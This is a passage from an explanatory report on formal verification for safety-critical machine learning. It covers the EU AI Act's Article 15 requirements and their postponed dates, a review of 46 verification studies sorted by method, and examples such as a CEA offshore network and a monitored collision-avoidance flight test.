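Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions. The article sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't require any particular method, so a proof could support a claim of robustness but wouldn't settle whether that level of robustness is "appropriate".

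These duties were due to apply earlier, but the EU has postponed them. According to the law firm Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment, essential services or law enforcement. A bank's model for deciding on personal loans would normally belong here.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

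The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own specifications. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The vendor's claims would then be subject only to ordinary contract and advertising law, so customers have to ask the questions themselves.

### Where the published evidence comes from

Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for research on formal methods for safety-critical machine learning, and selected 46 of 916 papers, published between 2020 and June 2025. Sorted by main method, they divide as follows:

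| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Reachable sets and other over-approximations | 12 |
| SMT solvers and abstraction refinement | 11 |
| Model checking | 9 |
| Runtime verification | 7 |
| Integer programming | 4 |
| Shields | 1 |
| Barrier functions | 1 |
| Statistical estimates of risk | 1 |

Eleven of the studies that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed verify neural network controllers, five verify policies from reinforcement learning and five verify perception networks. Only one deals with chatbots. It runs a monitor alongside the chatbot to check that the conversation follows a set protocol, which works only if the software first turns each message into structured data. Newcomb and Ochoa list the verification of large language models as a gap, but their search left out preprints and studies of security, so it would have missed much of the recent work on agents.

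Most of the evidence comes from small or medium-sized networks, and many experiments use narrow benchmarks with no tests in real conditions. Only seven of the 46 papers explicitly discuss their limitations, and six more do so in part. Readers of the other 33 have to work out for themselves what the proofs leave out.

In a more realistic case, Terrier reports that CEA verified a network that detects broken anchor lines on offshore platforms, and formally demonstrated its safe operating domain and its robustness to realistic disturbances. This evidence is valuable because the system is industrial. But the short account doesn't give the input ranges, the size of the disturbances or the tool's failures, so we can use it to answer only some of the seven questions.

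Newcomb and Ochoa also include a 2022 flight test in which Cofer and colleagues paired a neural network for collision avoidance with a monitor and a safe backup, much as in the Simplex architecture. The researchers used an SMT solver to check the monitor's design. They also generated code from a formal specification, with proofs of correctness at each step, to choose between the network's flight plan and the backup.
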